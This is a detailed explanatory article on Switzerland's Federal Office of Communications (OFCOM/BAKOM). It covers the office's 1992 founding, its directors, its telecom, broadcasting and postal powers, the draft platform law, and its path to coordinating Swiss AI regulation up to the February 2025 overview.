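# The Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM/BAKOM): history, mandate and its role in AI policy

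## Origins, place in government and directors

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) is responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting and the post. It opened in 1992 in the bilingual town of Biel/Bienne and belongs to the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC). Its abbreviation is OFCOM in English and French, BAKOM in German and UFCOM in Italian. It is unrelated to Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator.

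On its home page, *Enabling communication*, OFCOM calls itself the federal government's competence centre for media and telecommunications and adds that it has an important role in digitalisation. That second, looser role now includes artificial intelligence (AI). OFCOM was created to deal with telephones and television, but it gained a part in Swiss AI policy in February 2025, when it delivered the government's overview of the options for regulating AI. The size of that part depends on what a federal office can do in the Swiss system.

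### The Federal Council, its departments and its offices

Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, has seven equal members. Parliament elects them one by one, and they make the government's main decisions together. Each also heads a department, the Swiss equivalent of a ministry. Albert Rösti has headed DETEC since 2023. Swissinfo's *New Swiss government ministers elected to office* reported the election of Rösti, of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, and the Social Democrat Elisabeth Baume-Schneider to the government.

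Federal offices form the next level down. They draft laws and reports for the head of their department and apply the laws once they are in force. An office director is a senior official without a seat in the government. DETEC's organisation chart (UVEK in German) shows OFCOM beside six other offices, for transport, civil aviation, energy, roads, the environment and spatial development. The department's specialist bodies and regulators, including PostCom for the postal market and ElCom for electricity, appear separately.

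A federal office drafts a new law, and the Federal Council then opens a consultation (Vernehmlassung) in which cantons, parties and interest groups comment on the text. The government revises the draft in light of the comments and submits it to the two chambers of parliament, the National Council and the Council of States. A draft in consultation is not binding, and parliament may still change or reject it. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat befördert Postgesetzgebung ins digitale Zeitalter* (2026) reported in June that the Federal Council had sent partial revisions of the Postal Act and the Postal Organisation Act to consultation, so that Swiss Post can still fulfil its basic mandate as digitalisation changes people's habits.

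The Federal Council can adopt ordinances, the more detailed rules beneath an act, without a vote in parliament. In November 2026 it amended the Postal Services Ordinance so that the Confederation will subsidise the early delivery of regional and local newspapers with 25 million francs a year for seven years from 2027. Two weeks earlier it had brought amendments to the Radio and Television Act into force and adopted the matching ordinance provisions. OFCOM lists both decisions among its own media releases, although the Federal Council made them. Swiss announcements on AI can likewise come from OFCOM even when it had no power to adopt the text.

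### Why parliament wanted a separate office

Before 1992 the state enterprise PTT, which ran the post, the telephone and the telegraph, held a monopoly over the telephone network. The governing statute had been in force since 1922. A few people in the general secretariat of DETEC's predecessor, the Federal Department of Transport, Communications and Energy (German abbreviation EVED), were responsible for policy on telecommunications, radio and television.

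Gadient, a member of the Council of States, thought this arrangement was no longer adequate. In March 1990, with three co-signatories, Gadient submitted a postulate, a formal request that the government examine a question. *Postulat Gadient* (1990), in the Swiss Parliament's official record, contains the text and the debate of 20 September 1990. Gadient conceded that the small team had worked efficiently. But the constitution had a new article on radio and television, and parliament was working on two large bills, a Radio and Television Act and a Telecommunications Act, all of which would need people to carry them out.

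Liberalisation increased the workload. When one enterprise supplies everything, the state has few applicants to deal with. Once others may offer services, the state has to grant licences, set conditions and check that licence holders meet them. Gadient also pointed out that telecommunications and electronic media were closely linked, which was a reason to have one office handle both.

Gadient also argued that if the PTT lost its sovereign powers (making and enforcing the rules), the department would need a body of its own to exercise them. The committee working on the telecommunications bill was moving towards a strict separation between these powers and operational ones (running the network). It agreed that the new office could not wait, and on 11 September 1990 it unanimously told the administration to draft a clause adding the office to the bill. Adolf Ogi, the Federal Councillor in charge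 of the department, briefly supported the postulate, arguing only that a handful of staff could not take on all the work the two laws would bring.

According to the Swiss Parliament's summary of the telecommunications bill, the new office was undisputed, but the PTT's monopoly was contested. The Council of States voted to create the office on 13 December 1990, and the National Council followed on 21 March 1991. That day the National Council also refused, by 85 votes to 45, to give the Federal Council a general power to exempt networks from the monopoly. When the bill returned to the Council of States on 6 June, Ogi defended the stricter version, saying that the country needed a network without big holes, since this was not a cheese. The chamber supported him by 17 votes to 9. Both chambers passed the act on 21 June 1991 with no votes against.

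The remaining formality was to assign the new office to a department. The Federal Council had proposed EVED, and the Council of States approved this on 6 June by 26 votes to none. In the accompanying written report, printed in Swiss Parliament's *Zuweisung der Aemter an die Departemente* (1991), the committee's rapporteur, Kündig, justified the new office solely on the grounds that the general secretariat, a staff unit with very limited means, could no longer cope with enforcing the two acts.

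The postulate, Ogi's reply and Kündig's report all mention workload, but only Gadient's speech mentions separating rule-making from operations. This fits the form parliament chose, since it wanted capacity to carry out two laws and put that capacity under a minister. Taiwan later brought telecommunications and broadcasting together too, in 2006, but in a commission independent of the cabinet, according to *Vergleich der institutionellen Zuständigkeitsebenen für „Internet und Digitales“* (2017), a comparison of three countries by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

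### The first years in Biel/Bienne

OFCOM's first director was Marc Furrer. His directorship began on 1 April 1992, according to *FDETEC/Federal Office of Communications*, an entry in the Dodis database of Swiss diplomatic documents. The two early vice-directors were Frédéric Riehl and Peter Fischer, who was responsible for telecommunications.

According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the office's two main tasks at first were regulating radio and television and preparing the opening of the telecommunications market. OFCOM did not take over the management of radio frequencies from Telecom PTT until 1998. For six years, the dominant operator continued to administer a resource that its future competitors would need, and the separation that Gadient had asked for remained incomplete. The Dodis entry lists Swisscom, the successor to Telecom PTT, as a company under OFCOM's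 supervision.

Other European countries were also separating regulators from operators. According to a September 1992 memo that Dodis links to OFCOM, a plenary assembly in Athens turned CEPT, the European conference of postal and telecommunications administrations, into an association of regulatory authorities only.

Much of the surviving paperwork from 1994 concerns television. The German broadcaster RTL wanted a programme window for Switzerland, meaning Swiss content and advertising inside its German channel, and a March 1994 memo covered the organisational, commercial, legal and foreign-policy questions. RTL's Swiss lawyer had already complained about a motion that an OFCOM vice-director was said to have submitted at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. By May RTL's plan had failed. Furrer was by then discussing the new channel S Plus with the public broadcaster,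 and the private station TeleZüri with its publisher. OFCOM officials were therefore dealing with the Council of Europe about thirty years before it drew up its AI treaty.

It is less clear why OFCOM was based in Biel/Bienne. At the time, the federal government was trying to move parts of its administration to other towns. *Auslagerung von drei Bundesämtern* (Hirter, 1990) describes the slow progress of a plan to relocate three federal offices to Neuchâtel, Biel and Grenchen, with the Federal Statistical Office and its roughly 300 employees going to Neuchâtel. This policy may explain OFCOM's location, but the link is not documented. Neither Gadient's postulate nor the debate on the choice of department discusses where the office should be located.

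The parent department changed its name from EVED to DETEC in the late 1990s, and Dodis lists OFCOM under the new name from 1999. EVED's full German title mentioned only transport and energy, although the French one had always included communications. The new title names communications in both languages and puts the environment first.

### The office today

Five divisions do most of OFCOM's work. OFCOM's *Organisation chart* (2025), dated 3 April of that year, gives them and their heads as follows:

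| Division | Head |
|---|---|
| Media | Susanne Marxer |
| Telecom Services and Post | Matthias Hürlimann |
| Licences and Frequency Management | René Dönni Kuoni |
| Radio Monitoring and Equipment | Olivier Pauchard |
| Resources and Organisation | Christine Fuchs |

Three smaller units support the director: the managerial staff, the communication service and International Relations, which Thomas Schneider and Jorge Cancio lead jointly. The structure has hardly changed since 2017, when the German parliament's researchers found the same five divisions and three units, with slight differences in the names. None of the eight has AI in its title, so OFCOM produced its AI overview of February 2025 without a division for the subject.

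The office serves DETEC and also prepares the business of the Federal Communications Commission (ComCom), an independent body that makes certain decisions on telecommunications.

The Federal Council chooses the director. The head of the department chooses the deputy director, and the Federal Council only takes note, as it did in April 2024, when Rösti picked Dönni Kuoni. At this level the office mostly promotes people who already know it well. Dönni Kuoni, an economist also trained in electrical engineering, had joined the office in 1995 and had run the Telecom Services and Post Division since 2013 (OFCOM, 2024). The previous deputy director, Philippe Horisberger, had been at the office since 1993 and had led several Swiss delegations to the world conferences where states divide up the radio spectrum. Dönni Kuoni's old division went to Hürlimann, a lawyer who, according to a second release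 from OFCOM (2024), had joined the office in 2008 to handle legal proceedings.

### The directors

OFCOM has had four known directors.

| Director | Took office | Left office |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Furrer | 1 April 1992 | around the start of 2005 |
| Martin Dumermuth | 1 March 2005 | autumn 2013 |
| Philipp Metzger | January 2014 | 2020 |
| Bernard Maissen | 1 July 2020 | first half of 2026 |

Furrer became head of ComCom, the commission whose decisions OFCOM prepares. Zwahlen (2005) noted in *Martin Dumermuth wird neuer Präsident des Bundesamts für Kommunikation* that Furrer's successor at OFCOM, Dumermuth, had worked at the office for many years and was already a vice-director. In November 2013 Dumermuth left to run the Federal Office of Justice, which now drafts Switzerland's binding AI legislation.

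Metzger, a lawyer and telecommunications specialist, had joined OFCOM in 2007 as vice-director in charge of telecommunications services and had been deputy director since 2012. Gerber (2013), in *Direktor des Bundesamts für Kommunikation (BAKOM)*, listed the new director's main tasks: a revision of the Radio and Television Act, further development of the telecommunications rules, and a debate over reorganising public support for the media. Metzger's successor came from the media side of OFCOM.

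Bernard Maissen, born in 1961, came to the office from the news business. He studied history, German and journalism at university in Fribourg, then held several posts as a journalist and senior editor. He became editor-in-chief of the Swiss Telegraphic Agency, the national news agency, where he also sat on the executive board, and remained editor-in-chief until the end of 2017. His official biography (OFCOM, 2020) also mentions management studies and a place on the programme committee of the Swiss School of Journalism in Lucerne. Before joining the administration, he had sat since 2013 on the Federal Media Commission, which advises the government.

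OFCOM announced in *Bernard Maissen appointed Head of the Federal Office of Communications' Media Division* (2018) that Maissen would take over the division on 1 May 2018. Maissen became OFCOM's director on 1 July 2020, so the AI overview of February 2025 appeared under a director whose career had been in news.

Maissen was still in office at the start of 2026. *Switch to continue managing the .ch internet domain* (Eugster, 2026), published on 30 January, names Maissen as director in a photo caption. The photograph was taken after the signing of a contract with the Switch foundation, which runs the register of Swiss internet addresses. In early June, the board of the foundation behind the Swiss Press Council, which hears complaints about journalists' conduct, elected Maissen as its president. The announcement, *Bernard Maissen neuer Präsident der Stiftung Schweizer Presserat* (2026), already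 calls Maissen OFCOM's former director.

The departure must therefore fall between those two dates. OFCOM's organisation chart still showed Maissen in May 2026, but that page dates from April 2025 and may have been out of date. Judging from the year of birth and the age given in 2018, Maissen had probably turned 65 by the spring of 2026, which would fit an ordinary retirement. No source found in German, French or English gives the exact day or names the successor.

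## What OFCOM decides in telecommunications, media and post

OFCOM's mandate comes from the Telecommunications Act, the Radio and Television Act and the Postal Services Act. OFCOM says that it prepares decisions under these acts for the Federal Council, DETEC and ComCom. It also takes some decisions itself, and a draft law on internet platforms would let it take much more powerful ones.

OFCOM grants some radio licences itself, but for scarce or politically sensitive goods, such as mobile frequencies and broadcasting licences, it does the groundwork and another body decides. Meier and Leonarz (2013), in *Switzerland*, a chapter in a comparison of European media regulators, wrote that OFCOM "has no decision making powers". That is close to the truth for these goods but too strong as a general claim, since the same chapter lists the radio licences that OFCOM grants.

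### Telecommunications: who awards mobile frequencies

Two operators cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering with each other, so a mobile network needs a licence from ComCom for its own part of the radio spectrum. The Federal Council appoints ComCom's seven members, who must be independent specialists, but neither it nor DETEC can give them instructions. ComCom has its own secretariat, but by law OFCOM prepares and carries out ComCom's decisions.

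OFCOM drafts the terms of the tender, ComCom approves them, OFCOM runs the tender, and ComCom awards the licences. In 2019, OFCOM auctioned 5G frequencies on ComCom's behalf, and Salt, Sunrise and Swisscom together paid about 380 million francs. The next large award is for mobile licences from 2029. ComCom was already preparing it when the Federal Council chose a new president, according to *Martin Bürki becomes new Comcom President* (Landis, 2025). Bürki took office in August 2025 after 14 years as head of Ericsson Switzerland, part of a group that sells network equipment to operators.

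An unsuccessful bidder can appeal to the Federal Administrative Court. Its ruling is final, because the Federal Supreme Court does not hear appeals about licences that went to public tender.

OFCOM decides alone on more routine matters. Meier and Leonarz cite licences for company radio and amateur radio, which involve no telecommunications service for the public. ComCom has also delegated some of its tasks to the office. OFCOM manages the spectrum from day to day and tracks down interference. At World Cup ski races and other big sporting events, its specialists check that equipment is transmitting on the right frequencies.

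The office also polices the market for radio equipment, because a badly built device can disturb other people's communications. It can inspect products on sale and ban those that break the rules. A manufacturer or dealer can challenge a ban in the Federal Administrative Court and then, in most cases, in the Federal Supreme Court.

Cantons and municipalities, not OFCOM, issue permits for mobile antennas. The procedure has been slow because most technical changes to an antenna alter its radiation and so need a building permit. After a Federal Supreme Court ruling, Swisscom alone had to file 1,300 retroactive building applications by the end of 2024 for antennas it had converted to 5G.

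In November 2026 the Federal Council sent parliament an amendment to the Telecommunications Act that would simplify the permit procedure for mobile antennas. Many upgrades would need only an operating permit, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Bewilligungsverfahren für Mobilfunkantennen vereinfachen* (2026). The cantonal or city authority would have two months to check compliance with the radiation limits, which would stay the same. New antennas and larger structural changes would also still need a building permit. Residents could appeal under cantonal rules, but an appeal would delay the start of operation only in exceptional cases.

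### Broadcasting: licences, money and complaints

The Federal Council licenses SRG SSR, the public broadcaster, and has delegated the licensing of local radio and television stations to DETEC. OFCOM prepares the decisions for both, and for local stations this includes running the tender and assessing the applications. A rejected local applicant can appeal DETEC's decision to the Federal Administrative Court.

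A licence matters partly because it can bring public money. The Federal Council sets the radio and television fee that households and larger companies pay. Private households have paid 335 francs a year since 2021. Most of the revenue goes to SRG SSR, and a smaller share to local stations whose licences require them to provide a public service. OFCOM oversees the collection and distribution. DETEC's *Federal Office of Communications OFCOM* (2025) states that the aim is an adequate distribution among all regions of Switzerland, which matters most in rural and mountain areas with few advertisers.

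OFCOM has more power of its own in supervising advertising. The Radio and Television Act limits how long advertising may last, bans advertising for tobacco, political parties and religious groups, and forbids advertising breaks in children's programmes. SRG SSR may not carry any advertising on its radio stations. OFCOM checks that stations follow these rules and those on sponsorship and surreptitious advertising. Stations can appeal against its orders to the Federal Administrative Court and then the Federal Supreme Court.

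Complaints about what a programme reported go first to an ombudsman and then to the Independent Complaints Authority for Radio and Television (German abbreviation UBI), rather than to OFCOM. Only the Federal Supreme Court can review the UBI's decisions. For example, if a car manufacturer secretly paid a consumer programme for an item praising its car, OFCOM would deal with the hidden payment, while the UBI would decide a viewer's complaint that the programme misrepresented the facts about the car.

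This division of responsibilities protects broadcasters from the government. The constitution requires radio and television to present events accurately and to reflect the diversity of opinions. An office that answers to a minister would be badly placed to judge whether a report about that minister meets those requirements.

### The post

OFCOM's postal role is smaller and dates from 2012, when it began to help DETEC with postal policy and took charge of reviewing state support for newspaper delivery. The revision of postal law that the Federal Council put out for consultation in June 2026 would leave the main decisions to other bodies. According to Netzwoche, Swiss Post could ask DETEC to adjust its universal service, the minimum it must provide nationwide, if demand for a service fell below a set threshold. The Federal Council would then decide. Swiss Post would need approval from PostCom,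 the postal regulator, for larger acquisitions. The bill would also add the digital letter, part of the universal service since April 2026, to the act.

### The draft platform law

In October 2025 the Federal Council opened a consultation on a new act covering communication platforms and search engines (KomPG). OFCOM helped prepare the draft and would enforce the act. The explanatory report, BAKOM's *Vorentwurf des Bundesgesetzes über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen (VE-KomPG)* (2025), starts by observing that a few foreign companies set the rules for much of Swiss public debate. They decide who may speak on their services and who sees what, and users have little recourse.

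The draft applies only to services that at least 10 per cent of the population, or about 900,000 people, use once a month on average. OFCOM expects it to cover 5 to 15 companies. The draft excludes private chats, online marketplaces, newspapers' comment sections and non-profit services such as Wikipedia.

Under the draft *Bundesgesetz über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen* (Schweizerische Eidgenossenschaft, 2025), a platform must let users report posts they believe are illegal. If it removes a post or blocks an account, it must tell the user and give reasons. The user can then complain to the platform free of charge, and a qualified person must supervise how the complaint is handled. If that fails, the user can turn to an out-of-court settlement body approved by OFCOM. The platform must take part and bear most of the costs, but the body cannot impose a settlement.

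Providers of platforms and search engines must also label advertising, keep a public archive of it and disclose the main parameters of their recommendation systems. They must let users choose recommendations that do not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of users' behaviour and characteristics. Each year providers must assess the risks their services pose to society and pay for an independent evaluation. Researchers can ask OFCOM for access to a provider's data.

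OFCOM could order a provider to correct a breach. For serious breaches it could also impose a penalty of up to 6 per cent of average worldwide annual turnover. If its orders had no effect, it could tell Swiss telecommunications companies to restrict access to the provider's service. It would first have to give the provider 30 days to respond. Each restriction could last at most 30 days but would be renewable. Providers could appeal to the Federal Administrative Court and then to the Federal Supreme Court.

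#### The consultation and the changes

The Federal Council published the results on 14 October 2026. Of the 214 responses, 136 were positive, 53 negative and 13 neutral, and 12 gave no opinion. According to the October 2026 update of Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023), 22 of the 26 cantons welcomed the draft. Thurgau rejected it completely and Schwyz leaned towards rejection.

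Google and Meta opposed the draft, Microsoft tended to oppose it, and TikTok gave no rating. The parties against it were the liberal FDP, the small Christian-conservative EDU and the Swiss People's Party. Rösti belongs to the Swiss People's Party, although his department has to write the bill. Opponents argued, among other things, that the draft could threaten freedom of opinion and information, according to *Social Media* (2026), a news agency report on persoenlich.com.

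This concern has some basis, as acknowledged in the explanatory report. A platform that fears legal trouble may delete every post that users report, including lawful ones. The government responds that the draft creates no new offences and gives no authority the power to delete posts. The draft also sets no rigid deadlines for handling reports and lets users complain if their posts are removed. The government expects some people to speak more freely if they face fewer threats and insults.

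Swico (2026), the digital industry association, rejected the draft in its present form. The business federation economiesuisse (2026) supported it in principle but wanted it to stay narrow and set only minimum procedural standards.

The platforms already have to meet similar duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which raises the question of whether Switzerland needs its own law. A study for the government found that platforms would probably extend the EU rules to Switzerland only where excluding it would cost them more. Without a Swiss law, Swiss users would therefore remain worse off than users in the EU. Because the duties overlap, the added cost of a Swiss law would be modest. OFCOM estimates it at between 0.5 and 1.5 million francs a year for each service.

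Other critics wanted a stricter law. La Télé's *Protection des mineurs suisses sur les réseaux sociaux renforcée* (2026) reports that centre-left parties, media organisations and youth protection groups thought the draft did not go far enough. The Federal Council moved towards them, as its decisions of October 2026 show:

| Subject | Draft of October 2025 | Decision of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
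| Search engines | General definition, with no mention of AI | AI search engines expressly included |
| Reporting of posts | Procedure centred on nine offences, such as threats and incitement to hatred | Procedure for all presumably illegal content |
| Risks to minors | General risk assessment, with no duty to reduce the risks | Specific assessment of risks to minors and a duty to reduce them |
| Advertising to minors | No ban on targeting | Ban on advertising based on profiling |

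The explanatory report defined a search engine as a service that lets people search the internet on any subject and shows them various results. An AI service that writes a single answer from many websites fits this definition poorly, so the mention of AI search engines settles doubt about whether they are covered. The size threshold still applies. Hediger, in *Bundesrat will Jugendschutz ausbauen* (2026), confirms that smaller services will remain exempt, so an AI search engine with few Swiss users would have no duties under the law.

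In 2025 the government justified keeping the list of offences short by linking it to free speech, arguing that hate speech silences people in a way that copyright infringement, for example, does not. The wider reporting procedure strengthens the opponents' main objection, because platforms will now have to judge many more kinds of content and will have more occasions to delete something lawful.

ICTjournal's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports that the government has for now not included a ban on social media for minors. It will consider further protection after completing a separate report for parliament. DETEC has until the end of June 2027 to prepare the bill and must involve the Federal Social Insurance Office in the provisions on minors. Parliament will then debate it, and opponents can demand a popular vote by collecting enough signatures. The law could take effect in 2029 at the earliest.

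### How independent is OFCOM?

OFCOM works under a minister, but independent bodies take some of the most sensitive decisions in telecommunications and broadcasting. Under the draft platform law, which has no such body, OFCOM would investigate the companies, order changes and set the penalties.

In its February 2026 consultation reply, *Vernehmlassung zum Vorentwurf des Bundesgesetzes über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen (VE-KomPG)* (2026), ComCom supported the law's aims but called the concentration of powers in OFCOM institutionally unsatisfactory. It pointed out that the Digital Services Act, the model for the Swiss draft, requires an independent supervisor. Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands had given the task to their independent telecommunications regulators.

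ComCom proposed the model it knows from telecommunications. OFCOM would examine the companies' reports, supervise them day to day and prepare cases, while ComCom would decide on measures and penalties. ComCom argued that this would limit political pressure from Switzerland and abroad and give civil society more confidence in the supervisor. ComCom has an interest in the outcome, since the proposal would increase its powers. Still, the argument about pressure from abroad is serious, because most of the companies are foreign and a penalty of several per cent of worldwide turnover could become a diplomatic matter for the government to which OFCOM belongs.

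The government wants OFCOM to handle the supervision mainly for practical reasons. The office already carries out most federal tasks in communications, so it has much of the necessary expertise, and Switzerland would not need a new authority. The supervision would require at least five full-time positions and about two million francs a year, which the companies would pay through fees and a levy. The government also says OFCOM would check the companies' procedures without reviewing individual posts. That gives a minister fewer opportunities to influence what people say online than direct control of content would. The changes announced in October 2026 leave the supervision with OFCOM.

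The right of appeal protects companies from unlawful penalties. It protects users much less if OFCOM is too lenient, because the office may reduce or waive a penalty, and a company that escapes one has no reason to go to court. ComCom's model would solve only part of this problem, because independent commissioners would set the penalties but an office inside the ministry would still prepare the cases.

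## How AI policy came to OFCOM, up to the report of February 2025

Since the late 1990s, OFCOM had coordinated federal policy on the "information society" and represented Switzerland in international talks about the internet, in addition to its duties in telecommunications, broadcasting and the post. It came to work on AI mainly through this international work, and it wrote the government's report on AI although other parts of the administration also had a claim to the subject.

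### From the information society to Digital Switzerland

On 18 February 1998 the Federal Council adopted its first strategy for an information society and asked the departments for action plans. A group led by OFCOM coordinated the various activities, according to the Federal Statistical Office (BFS). Switzerland ranked fourth for internet host computers per 1,000 inhabitants, but an OECD study rated its use of the technology as only medium, according to CEST (2002), a centre for science and technology studies. A later update by the Federal Council kept the 1998 aim of putting the new technologies to use quickly, in a coordinated way and for everyone's benefit.

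The United Nations then took up the subject at its World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. OFCOM's director, Marc Furrer, led the Swiss delegation. He argued in *Die Informationsgesellschaft geht alle etwas an* that private companies should develop as freely as possible within a framework of rules, which the state oversees and can enforce with sanctions.

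The summits also drew OFCOM into internet governance, the question of who sets the rules for the internet and how. The office represents Switzerland at the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum and at its European counterpart, EuroDIG, where companies, engineers and civil society groups debate alongside governments. In 2014 OFCOM and the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) launched the Geneva Internet Platform, a neutral information service on digital governance, which the DiploFoundation runs.

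The Swiss government renewed its information-society strategy in 2012 and replaced it with a broader one in 2016. The Federal Council's *Strategie „Digitale Schweiz“* set out goals ranging from economic growth to equal opportunities and gave the government the role of moderator in a national dialogue on digitalisation. On 1 January 2021, a new sector of the Federal Chancellery, which is the government's staff office, took over the tasks of OFCOM's Digital Switzerland unit, according to the Chancellery's *Digital Transformation and ICT Steering*. The new sector also absorbed the unit that had steered the government's own information technology. OFCOM thus lost coordination of the national digital strategy almost three years before it received the AI mandate.

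### The 2019 working group

The State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (German abbreviation SBFI), rather than OFCOM, led the first broad federal study of AI. In autumn 2018, on the Federal Council's instructions, the economics and education department set up an interdepartmental working group. The state secretariat supplied the chair, Gregor Haefliger, and the project leader, Christian Busch. Four of the 16 members came from the state secretariat, and two, Thomas Schneider and Michael Stämpfli, came from OFCOM.

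The group's report, SBFI's *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz*, divided AI into 17 subjects and assigned each to the offices already responsible for it. OFCOM shared responsibility for three: international bodies, media and the public, and data and intellectual property. Health, finance, transport, education and the labour market went to other offices. The group concluded that Swiss law was broadly suitable for AI and needed no fundamental changes, but warned that rapid technical progress could soon change this.

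It nevertheless recommended several new tasks for OFCOM. One was a report on intermediaries, the search engines and social networks through which the public now gets much of its information. The Media Division had already done preparatory work in BAKOM's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Medien & Öffentlichkeit* (2019), on which the Federal Chancellery collaborated. The working group wanted the new report by spring 2021, but it was published in November 2021 as BAKOM's *Intermediäre und Kommunikationsplattformen* (2021), a study of how these services affect public communication and how the state might respond. OFCOM later pursued the subject in the draft platform law.

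The working group also wanted OFCOM to help the state secretariat write AI guidelines for the federal government. The Federal Council adopted seven guidelines in 2020 and gave OFCOM the job of monitoring them. OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) describes the surveys of the administration that the office carried out in 2022 and 2024. In the second survey, just over a third of respondents saw a need for changes, mainly because the guidelines were too general to have much effect on individual projects. Monitoring the guidelines gave OFCOM a regular AI task across the whole administration but no power over other offices.

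### Thomas Schneider and the AI Convention

International Relations, Schneider's part of OFCOM, was already following AI in many international forums. In August 2019 the Projektgruppe «Internationale Gremien und künstliche Intelligenz» (2019), which contributed to the working group's report, listed some 45 international bodies and processes concerned with AI. OFCOM was responsible for about ten, several of them jointly with other offices. The research secretariat covered most of the European Union's AI groups, and the FDFA dealt with autonomous weapons.

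Schneider was the federal contact for a UNESCO conference on AI in March 2019 and for the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation. The panel's Swiss member was Doris Leuthard, who had headed DETEC until 2018. The project group thought such work especially important for Switzerland because small states were finding it harder to enforce their own rules against global technology companies.

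Governments disagreed about whether AI belonged with telecommunications. In November 2018, members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, failed to agree on an AI resolution. Some Arab states wanted a larger role for the agency, while the United States and the United Kingdom wanted it to keep to technical and telecommunications questions.

The Council of Europe approached AI through human rights and the media, which suited OFCOM better. OFCOM represented Switzerland on the Council of Europe's steering committee on media and the information society, which Switzerland chaired. An expert group under that committee drafted a declaration on the manipulative potential of algorithms, which the Council of Europe adopted in February 2019. Later that month, it announced at a conference in Helsinki that it would consider a binding legal instrument on AI.

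Schneider chaired the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, where 57 countries, including all G7 members, negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the AI Convention). The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. It was the first binding international agreement on AI, and Switzerland signed it in March 2025.

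The AI Convention requires states to protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law from an AI system's design to its retirement. Its principles cover human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. States must provide legal remedies, assess the risks and harmful effects of AI, and set up effective oversight. The treaty does not ban any uses of AI itself, but states must consider whether some call for a ban or moratorium.

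The treaty's rules apply directly to public authorities. States must also address the risks from private companies' AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare how they intend to do so. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states may choose whether to apply it to national security. Research and development is also largely exempt. These exceptions, and states' freedom in how they regulate companies, made it easier for very different countries to agree, but they mean that ratification alone is a poor guide to how strict a country's AI law will be.

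### The Plateforme Tripartite

OFCOM set up the Plateforme Tripartite to prepare for the UN summit of 2003 and has maintained it since. The forum is open to anyone in Switzerland with an interest in digital governance. Members meet several times a year, in person or online, and exchange information between meetings. According to OFCOM's *The Plateforme Tripartite for digital governance and artificial intelligence in Switzerland* (2024), the forum had around 300 members from business, civil society, universities, the internet's technical community and all levels of government.

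A separate administrative committee of about 80 officials from every department coordinates Swiss positions in international talks on AI and helps monitor the federal AI guidelines. The 2019 working group recommended using the platform immediately as a national network of AI expertise, which meant the government did not have to create a new one.

The platform lets OFCOM hear objections before a formal consultation begins. Because membership is open, the participants are the people and organisations with the time and interest to attend. OFCOM can learn from them which arguments people are making, but not how widely the Swiss public shares those views.

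### The mandate of November 2023

On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council instructed DETEC, through OFCOM, and the FDFA, through its Europe Division, to prepare by the end of 2024 an overview of possible approaches to regulating AI. Members of parliament were already calling for legal clarity, and the government had promised a fundamental decision on AI regulation in the first half of its 2023–2027 legislative plan.

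The Federal Council left the outcome open but set conditions. The two bodies had to start from existing Swiss law and look for approaches compatible with both the AI Convention and the EU's AI Act. They also had to pay particular attention to fundamental rights, take technical standards into account and assess the cost and institutions each approach would require. Education, infrastructure, security, sustainability and cantonal law were left aside.

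About 25 federal agencies took part through a coordination group on EU digital policy, which OFCOM and the Europe Division led. Within the group, the two formed a core team with the Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) and the FDFA's Directorate of International Law. OFCOM ran the secretariat. During 2024 it also held meetings through the Plateforme Tripartite, and officials discussed AI regulation with the cantonal governments. Rösti chaired a meeting of outside experts on 11 September. DETEC's *Digital Switzerland advisory committee* (2024) reports only broad agreement at the meeting that Switzerland should use AI's opportunities while keeping the risks to society small.

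#### Why OFCOM?

The overview records the mandate but gives no reason why OFCOM received it, so any explanation has to be based on the office's earlier work.

The best clue to why these two bodies received the mandate is that they already led the coordination group, which dealt with EU digital policy, including the AI Act. OFCOM and the FDFA had also shared responsibility for international AI bodies in 2019. The Federal Council wanted an approach compatible with two international texts, so it made sense to turn to officials who were following both.

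OFCOM already monitored the guidelines and had a forum for outside groups, which probably helped bring AI policy to the office. The national digital strategy is a weaker explanation, because the Federal Chancellery had taken over its coordination by then. Technical or legal expertise is not a convincing reason either, since the research secretariat had led the earlier AI study and the FOJ was better placed to examine the law, which it did for the overview.

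### The four analyses

The overview, dated 12 February 2025, is based on four analyses. The first three appeared separately on the same day, and the fourth is a chapter of the overview.

OFCOM, with support from the FDFA, compared 20 countries on six continents. It found no dominant model. The United Kingdom and Israel preferred rules for individual sectors, while Brazil, Canada and South Korea were working on laws covering all sectors. Outside the EU, very few countries had binding rules specifically for AI by autumn 2024. Most of the 20 countries had a national AI strategy or action plan, which Switzerland lacked, and all 20 saw a need to act.

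The FOJ examined Swiss law against the AI Convention. Existing law seemed sufficient on democratic processes and public consultation, but fell short on transparency, legal remedies and procedural safeguards. Switzerland had no rules for a general system of assessing AI risks or for oversight of the treaty's obligations, and would need to create them. Voluntary measures by companies would not be enough without some action by the state.

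The FOJ saw less need for change in other areas. It considered liability law worded openly enough for courts to deal with new technology, and it thought patent law was working well. Copyright was harder because lawyers disagreed about whether training an AI system on protected works requires permission. If it does, legislators would need to give developers a lawful way to train their systems, and if it does not, they may need to protect the interests of authors and publishers by other means.

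The sectoral analysis, published by BAKOM, drew on a survey of 66 federal agencies, of which 41 replied. Although their fields ranged from energy to policing, they described similar problems: opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination. About 80 per cent of the respondents were open to an approach covering all sectors. This carries some weight because a purely sectoral approach would have left these agencies in control of their own rules. However, the agencies least affected by AI may have been the least likely to reply.

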